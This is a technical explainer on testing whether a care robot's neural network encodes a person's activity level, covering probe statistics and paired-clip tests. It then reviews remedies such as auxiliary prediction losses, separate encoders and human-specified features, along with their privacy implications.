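With 100 training clips per group, a score of 52% would be strong evidence against a shift of 3 standard deviations but little evidence against a shift of 1. The best linear reader could use a shift of 1 to get 69% right, but this probe would barely detect it.

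*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a study of language models and brain recordings, plants artificial signals of many strengths and estimates how often the analysis detects each one. According to the paper, the detection threshold applies to these artificial signals and doesn't translate directly into the strength of real ones. The same is true for the robot, because a planted shift lies along one direction, while real activity might show up as a combination of several activations that no linear probe can read. The engineer should therefore also plant a nonlinear signal, for instance by making the label depend on whether two activations have the same sign.

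Recovering the person's place isn't as good a test of a probe as recovering a planted signal. A probe that can tell bed from armchair shows that the recording and fitting worked, but the places are 10 standard deviations apart in this layer, so the probe may still miss a much weaker signal.

### Learning curves

Each row of the table is also a learning curve. If accuracy rises from 56% to 64% to 68% as the number of clips grows, the probe has probably found a weak signal, but an engineer who stopped at 100 clips per group could easily have reported that there was none. A curve that stays near 50% up to 10,000 clips is much better evidence that the information is absent.

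*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) proposes a way to plan how many examples to collect. Researchers run two probes in a small pilot study and put half the difference between their scores into a formula, which gives the number of training examples needed to confirm the difference. If they split the data 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, they need 1.25 times that many examples in total. The procedure has trouble when the pilot scores are nearly equal, as they are for the care robot. The engineer can instead start from the smallest effect that would matter and use planted signals to find out how many clips are needed to detect it.

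A probe's learning curve can be flat even when the information is present. The probe may need a great deal of data to find a feature that depends on several activations at once, and its score may stay near 50% until then. Planting a nonlinear signal and plotting the probe's learning curve on it would show how much data that takes.

### What a score of 52% allows

The test set is a sample too. If the 200 clips were independent, the standard error of the score would be

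√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

and a 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 45% to 59%. If the engineer had decided in advance that 60% was the lowest accuracy worth having, this interval would just rule it out.

But clips of the same person aren't independent. A probe that misreads one person's posture will probably misread it again in the next clip. Say there are ten clips for each of 20 people, and the correlation between the probe's results on two clips of the same person is 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of

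1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

so the 200 clips are worth only about 54 independent ones. The interval widens to about 39% to 65%, which includes the 60% that the engineer wanted to rule out.

Extra clips of the same people wouldn't narrow the interval much. With 100 clips for each of the 20 people, it would still run from about 40% to 64%. The same total spread over 200 people, ten clips each, would shrink it to about 48% to 56%. To rule out 60% after scoring 52%, the engineer would need about 56 people with ten clips each.

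Even a very narrow interval describes only the accuracy of the probe that the engineer trained. If that probe had too few training clips to find a weak signal, testing it on a million people would give a precise estimate of its poor accuracy but wouldn't show that the signal is absent. Wrong test labels would also pull its score towards 50%.

### Pairs that differ only in movement

The engineer can avoid much of this uncertainty by constructing pairs of clips that differ only in movement. In one, a person sits still in the armchair, and in the other, the same person plucks at a sleeve. Separate recordings are nearly impossible to match because the light and the camera's noise always vary a little, so it is easier to edit the moving arm into a copy of the still clip or to render both clips in a simulator. The engineer then runs both clips through the frozen network from the same memory state,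 with any random components switched off.

If the stacked frames are identical, perhaps because they fall in a pause between two movements, the robot's input does not contain the difference. If the frames differ but the representations are identical to the last digit, the layer has discarded the difference, as pooling and rounding can easily do when few pixels change. Any probe must then give both clips the same answer and be wrong about one of them.

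For those pairs, this is direct evidence that the information is absent, and it doesn't depend on the choice of probe, the amount of training data or a confidence interval. The same representation now occurs with two different labels, which didn't happen in the thought experiment about the lookup table. The engineer should compare the representations at every time step, because a difference at any of them could reveal the movement.

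More often, the two representations will differ slightly. This alone doesn't show that the layer encodes activity, since almost any change to the image might alter some activations. The engineer can make control pairs with an irrelevant change of similar size, such as a swaying curtain, and compare how much the representations differ in the two kinds of pairs.

A better test is whether movement shifts the representation in a consistent direction. With 50 pairs from different people, the engineer can take 40, subtract the still clip's representation from the moving clip's in each, and average the differences. In the other ten pairs, the moving clip should lie further along this average direction than the still one. If the direction were meaningless, this would happen in all ten pairs only about once in a thousand tries. The test can detect much weaker signals than an ordinary probe, because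 the person, room and light are the same within each pair and cancel out.

Identical representations for a pair of inputs prove absence only for the movements and scenes tested. A layer's representation may stay the same when someone plucks at a sleeve but change a lot when the same person stands up and paces. If all 30 randomly chosen scenes gave identical representations, up to about 10% of such scenes could still give different ones, at 95% confidence.

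### From results to a verdict

No single test rules out every explanation. A failed probe on the last layer could mean that the frames never showed the movement, that the network discarded it, or that the probe was too weak. Unless paired clips have identical representations, "discarded" means only that none of the probes the engineer tried could find the feature, even though they found planted signals of a relevant size. The 52% score from 20 people belongs in the last row of the table until the engineer has run the other tests.

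| Robot's frames and earlier layers | Last hidden layer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the frames fail, although they find planted movement of a relevant size; in paired clips the frames are identical | Every probe fails | Never observable |
| A reader of the frames or an earlier layer succeeds on new people | Every probe fails, although the same probes find planted signals of a relevant size; in paired clips the representations are identical | Discarded |
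| A reader succeeds on new people | A linear probe fails, but a nonlinear probe or one with much more data succeeds on new people and beats its control | Present but hard to read |
| A reader succeeds on new people | A linear probe succeeds on new people, but the plot shows no groups | Present but unclustered |
| Any result, or not yet tested | Every probe fails, but the probes also miss planted signals or the confidence interval includes a useful score | Undecided |

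## How can a missing variable be supplied to the agent?

How to supply a missing variable depends on why it is missing. For instance, if the frames never showed the movement, a network trained to predict activity will only learn to predict it from correlates such as the time of day.

| Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Never observable | Longer video, memory or another sensor |
| Discarded | Read it from the frames or an earlier layer, add a loss that predicts it, or change the reward so that it matters |
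| Present but hard to read | Add a loss that makes it linearly readable, or use a nonlinear reader |
| Present but unclustered | Nothing to supply, since a linear probe can already read it |
| Undecided | Better tests before any change to the robot |

### Giving the robot more to observe

The care robot's stacked frames span 0.2 seconds. The engineer could space them further apart, but widely spaced frames can miss regular movement. The person rocking in the armchair passes through the upright position once a second, so frames taken at those moments would seem to show someone sitting still. A frame every quarter of a second would show the rocking, but covering ten seconds would then take 40 frames.

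Memory can supply a missing variable without storing many past frames. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes a legged robot that walks without a camera and carries a summary of its past observations from step to step. The summary is trained to reconstruct information available only in the simulator. The paper proves that the best policy with the summary does at least as well as the best policy without it, because a policy can always ignore the extra input. However, training may not find the best policy.

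Another sensor can be simpler. A wristband measures movement directly, and a microphone could pick up distress that the camera can't see.

### Reading the variable with a separate encoder

If a reader can recover the variable from the frames but the last hidden layer has lost it, the engineer can keep the reader and pass its output to the policy. *PRISM* (Chen, Taketsugu and Ukita, 2026) does something similar for a simulated robot crossing a crowded room, using an encoder that infers how readily each person nearby gives way.

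The training labels come from the simulator, which gives each person a "social stiffness" between 0 and 1. Despite the name, 0 means aggressive and 1 means cautious. Aggressive people look 2 seconds ahead, notice others within 2 metres and leave no safety margin. Cautious people look 10 seconds ahead, notice others within 10 metres and leave a margin of 15 cm.

The encoder takes three seconds of positions and velocities for one person and everyone around them, and outputs 128 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it with three losses. The first measures error in reconstructing the person's path, and the second measures error in predicting the stiffness. The third, Rank-N-Contrast, penalises the encoder when people with different stiffness get closer representations than people with similar stiffness. The researchers then froze the encoder and gave the policy eight numbers derived from its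 output, plus a confidence score that falls when the estimate fluctuates.

They compared this policy with HEIGHT, the same navigation policy without the nine extra numbers, over 500 episodes in each of five settings:

| Setting | HEIGHT success | PRISM success | HEIGHT collisions | PRISM collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (5–9 people, 8–12 obstacles) | 81% | 88% | 19% | 12% |
| Fewer people (0–4) | 89% | 95% | 11% | 5% |
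| More people (10–14) | 74% | 80% | 26% | 20% |
| Fewer obstacles (3–7) | 87% | 89% | 13% | 11% |
| More obstacles (13–17) | 73% | 77% | 27% | 23% |

If the episodes were independent, the gain in the first row would be about three standard errors, but the gains in the last two rows would be at most one and a half, small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the policy training with other random seeds.

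It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the stiffness. The encoder's average error in predicting it was 0.203, only modestly better than the 0.25 that always guessing 0.5 would give if stiffness was spread evenly from 0 to 1. The policy may have benefited mainly from a summary of three seconds of motion. Testing one policy with the true stiffness and another with an encoder trained only to reconstruct paths would help settle this, but the study includes neither.

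In t-SNE plots coloured by stiffness, the encoder's representations formed a gradient whenever training included the ranking loss. Without that loss, the colours were broadly mixed, even for an encoder trained to reconstruct paths and predict stiffness. Yet that encoder's prediction error was 0.207, almost the same as the full model's.

For the care robot, a comparable encoder would take ten seconds of video and pass on an estimate of activity level. This would be harder than in the simulation, where the encoder received exact positions instead of camera images. Stiffness labels are also not available for real people.

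### Adding a prediction to the loss

The engineer can instead train the robot's own network to keep the variable, by adding a second term to its loss:

L_total = L_task + λ · L_prediction

L_task is the original reinforcement learning loss. L_prediction is the error of a small readout, often linear, that predicts activity level from the layer's activations. Training reduces this error by updating both the readout and the network, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves the network unchanged. Engineers usually discard the readout after training, so the robot doesn't need activity labels once deployed.

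The weight λ sets how much task performance the network should give up for a better prediction. If the layer has room for both, it may give up nothing. But suppose a single activation has to carry two independent signals of equal variance, one for the task and one for activity, mixed in proportions cos θ and sin θ. The best linear readouts then miss a share sin²θ of the task signal and cos²θ of the activity signal, and the total loss is

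sin²θ + λ · cos²θ

When λ is below 1, the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the activation carries only the task signal. When λ is above 1, the loss is lowest where the activation carries only activity. With a second activation, both errors could be zero for any λ.

The useful value of λ depends on the size and units of both losses, so a value that works in one system is a poor guide for another. Zahorodnii (2025) used values up to 64 in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*. The study trained recurrent networks to predict what comes next in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly between pipes. The networks received 180 simulated laser distances, compressed to eight numbers. The added loss trained linear probes to recover the bird's vertical position, vertical velocity and rotation.

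All three became easier to decode. Other features of the game, which the added loss left out, also became more decodable than in an untrained network, but only when training included the probes. The networks' error on their main task, predicting the next observation, fell on both training and test data as λ rose to 64, and adding the probes helped about as much as doubling the network's size. With the probes, 62.5% of the larger networks finished training without diverging, compared with 10% without them. When the networks had to continue from their own predictions, the probes reduced the build-up of errors between pipes but not while the bird was passing through them.

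The care robot might not get the same improvement without a trade-off. The bird's position and velocity largely determine what its sensor will detect next, so the same information helped reduce both losses. If the care robot's reward doesn't depend on activity, less of the same information will help reduce both losses. Zahorodnii also ignored the game's rewards, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would play better.

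*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) measured the success of a robot that plans from images. The robot chooses actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to that of a goal image. On a task with stacked cubes, an outcome counted as a success only if the robot's hand was within 2 cm of its goal and the cubes were within 4 cm of theirs. Before the loss was added, a linear readout of the hand's position had a median error of 3.15 cm.

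Training the network to predict the hand's position with a loss weight of λ = 1 cut the error for the hand to 0.14 cm, but the success rate did not rise above its original 30.1%. The error for the cube at the bottom of the stack, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm. With λ = 0.03, the success rate rose by 5.25 percentage points. It rose by 5.05 points when the loss covered both the hand and the cubes. These figures come from one trained network per condition, but they suggest that supervising one variable heavily can make the network encode another variable less accurately, even when the task needs it.

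In another of the study's systems, the network received the hand's position as an input, but its representation did not retain that position to within 2 cm. Adding the prediction loss raised success in that system by 7.1 points. An engineer who uses a separate encoder to pass activity level to the policy therefore still has to check that later layers keep it.

### When the variable is readable but unused

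A prediction loss makes a variable decodable, but the policy may still not use it. In one of Hara and Suzuki's systems, built on the pretrained video model V-JEPA 2, the loss halved the readout error for the hand, but the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that robot models can encode an instruction without following it. The researchers kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Yet linear probes could accurately identify the newly named object from the models' representations.

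In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that more decodability helped a lot in similar robot models that predict future video as well as actions. With λ = 0.25, they trained linear readouts to mark the named object in the image, without demonstrating the actions for the new instructions. One model's success rate on instructions that conflicted with its usual behavior rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

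Ji and colleagues explain this as a competition between a weak signal from the instruction and a strong signal from habit. To test this idea, they amplified the instruction's effect on the original model's activations, without further training. On a subset of the tasks, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. The instruction signal could therefore already influence the model's actions but was too weak to override habit. The added loss also lowered the same model's success on its original tasks from 94.0% to 89.2%, and another model's rate of valid grasps from 95.2% to 64.4%.

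Those robots had already learned to act on instructions. A care robot whose reward has never depended on activity may have no connection between activity and action to strengthen, so the engineer would also have to change the reward. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 whenever it speaks to an agitated person. Speaking to someone in the armchair then earns a different reward depending on whether that person is calm or agitated, so the two states are no longer equivalent under bisimulation.

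Reward alone may still not be enough to teach the agent the missing variable. In Allchin's division-by-five task, the agent did much better after receiving clues about the hidden state. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *From Cognition to Precognition*, used both reward and added prediction losses to train a robot that navigates among simulated people using depth images and memory. The reward penalises the robot for colliding with people, coming within 2 metres of them or blocking the paths they are about to take. The added losses train the network to predict how many people there are, where they are and where they will go, with labels from the simulator. The robot reached its goal in 55% of episodes, the best result among the methods compared.

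Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception*, added another loss that trains this system to predict each person's collision risk. In a competition, their robot succeeded in 65.6% of episodes, against 54.0% for the original system. But they report no comparison with and without the new loss, and they trained for about 75 million steps, whereas Gong and colleagues trained for 10 million. The risk labels also depend only on a person's distance, so someone pacing in distress would get the same label as someone standing calmly at the same spot.

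### Asking people which features matter

An engineer may not know in advance which variables to supply. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) argue that robots should ask the people they work with, because those people will judge whether the robot succeeds. Demonstrations show how to do a task, but they show only indirectly what matters in it. Bobu and Peng therefore propose that a robot first learn the relevant features from people and then use those features to learn the task.

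People give imprecise numerical labels, so the proposal favours other kinds of input. In a "feature trace", a person guides the robot from a situation where a feature is strong to one where it is weak. A carer can't guide someone from agitation to calm on request, but could order recorded clips from most to least agitated. A network might learn from this order using a ranking loss like PRISM's.

Later work tries to make the questions more specific. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. Wide variation could mean that the person didn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature improved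 the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The learned reward fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current behaviour. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results show the benefit of naming the feature but not how reliably the robot can identify it.

That method starts from a list of candidate features, which might not include agitation. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people extend the list in ordinary language. A language model can use a comment like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to add the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics and remove features that don't matter. In simulated tests that needed all three kinds of edit, its method scored 0.99 out of 1, against 0.69 for a method that could only add features. According to the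 paper, the language model's common sense fails for unusual personal preferences. This could matter in a home where pacing is a sign of distress for one person and a daily habit for another.

People can also point to features physically. *CIVIL* (2025), for example, uses markers and language to show a robot which objects matter. A robot can easily compute distances to laptops and cups once it has located them, but a carer who says that agitation matters has identified the variable without giving the robot a way to measure it.

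### Errors that the network learns from its labels

If the agitation labels come from human raters, training with an added loss also fits the network to their errors. Random errors do limited harm. If raters flip 15% of labels at random, the best prediction for a clip with true probability p of agitation is 0.15 + 0.7p, so the clips are still ranked correctly.

Consistent errors are worse. Suppose raters label silent distress "calm" 60% of the time. The best prediction from those labels is a 40% chance of agitation, so a robot that responds only when the chance exceeds 50% would treat all those clips as calm. More clips labelled the same way would reinforce the wrong prediction, and testing the network on those raters' labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

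Labels from instruments can be faulty too. In one of Hara and Suzuki's tasks, the recorded joint angles of a robot arm did not reset after a full turn, so the same pose could have several labels. The trained readout's median error was ten times the tolerance for success, and the added loss did not improve the robot's performance.

### Exposing a person's state

A loss that makes agitation linearly readable for the policy also makes it readable for anyone with access to the activations. Discarding the readout after training doesn't prevent this, because someone with the logged activations and some labelled clips could fit a new one. They could then tell, hour by hour, when a person with dementia was distressed. Leaving agitation out of the loss doesn't guarantee privacy, given the overlearning that Song and Shmatikov found, but supervising it makes decoding easier and more accurate. In Zahorodnii's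 networks, supervision also made features outside the loss easier to decode, so a care robot's network might expose other information about the person.

PRISM infers a trait of each passer-by without their involvement, which Chen and colleagues call "social eavesdropping". A robot could use this to push past people who tend to give way. Chen and colleagues point out that their reward does not explicitly encourage such behaviour, because it penalises entering anyone's personal space, whatever their inferred style.

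A separate encoder gives the engineer more control than an added loss. It can run on the robot, delete its own activations after each estimate and pass the policy only "low", "medium" or "high". Each estimate then gives the policy at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the person. The engineer can also switch the encoder off without retraining the policy, if the policy was also trained without it. But a day's record of estimates would still show when the person was restless, so the engineer would have to protect or delete it too.
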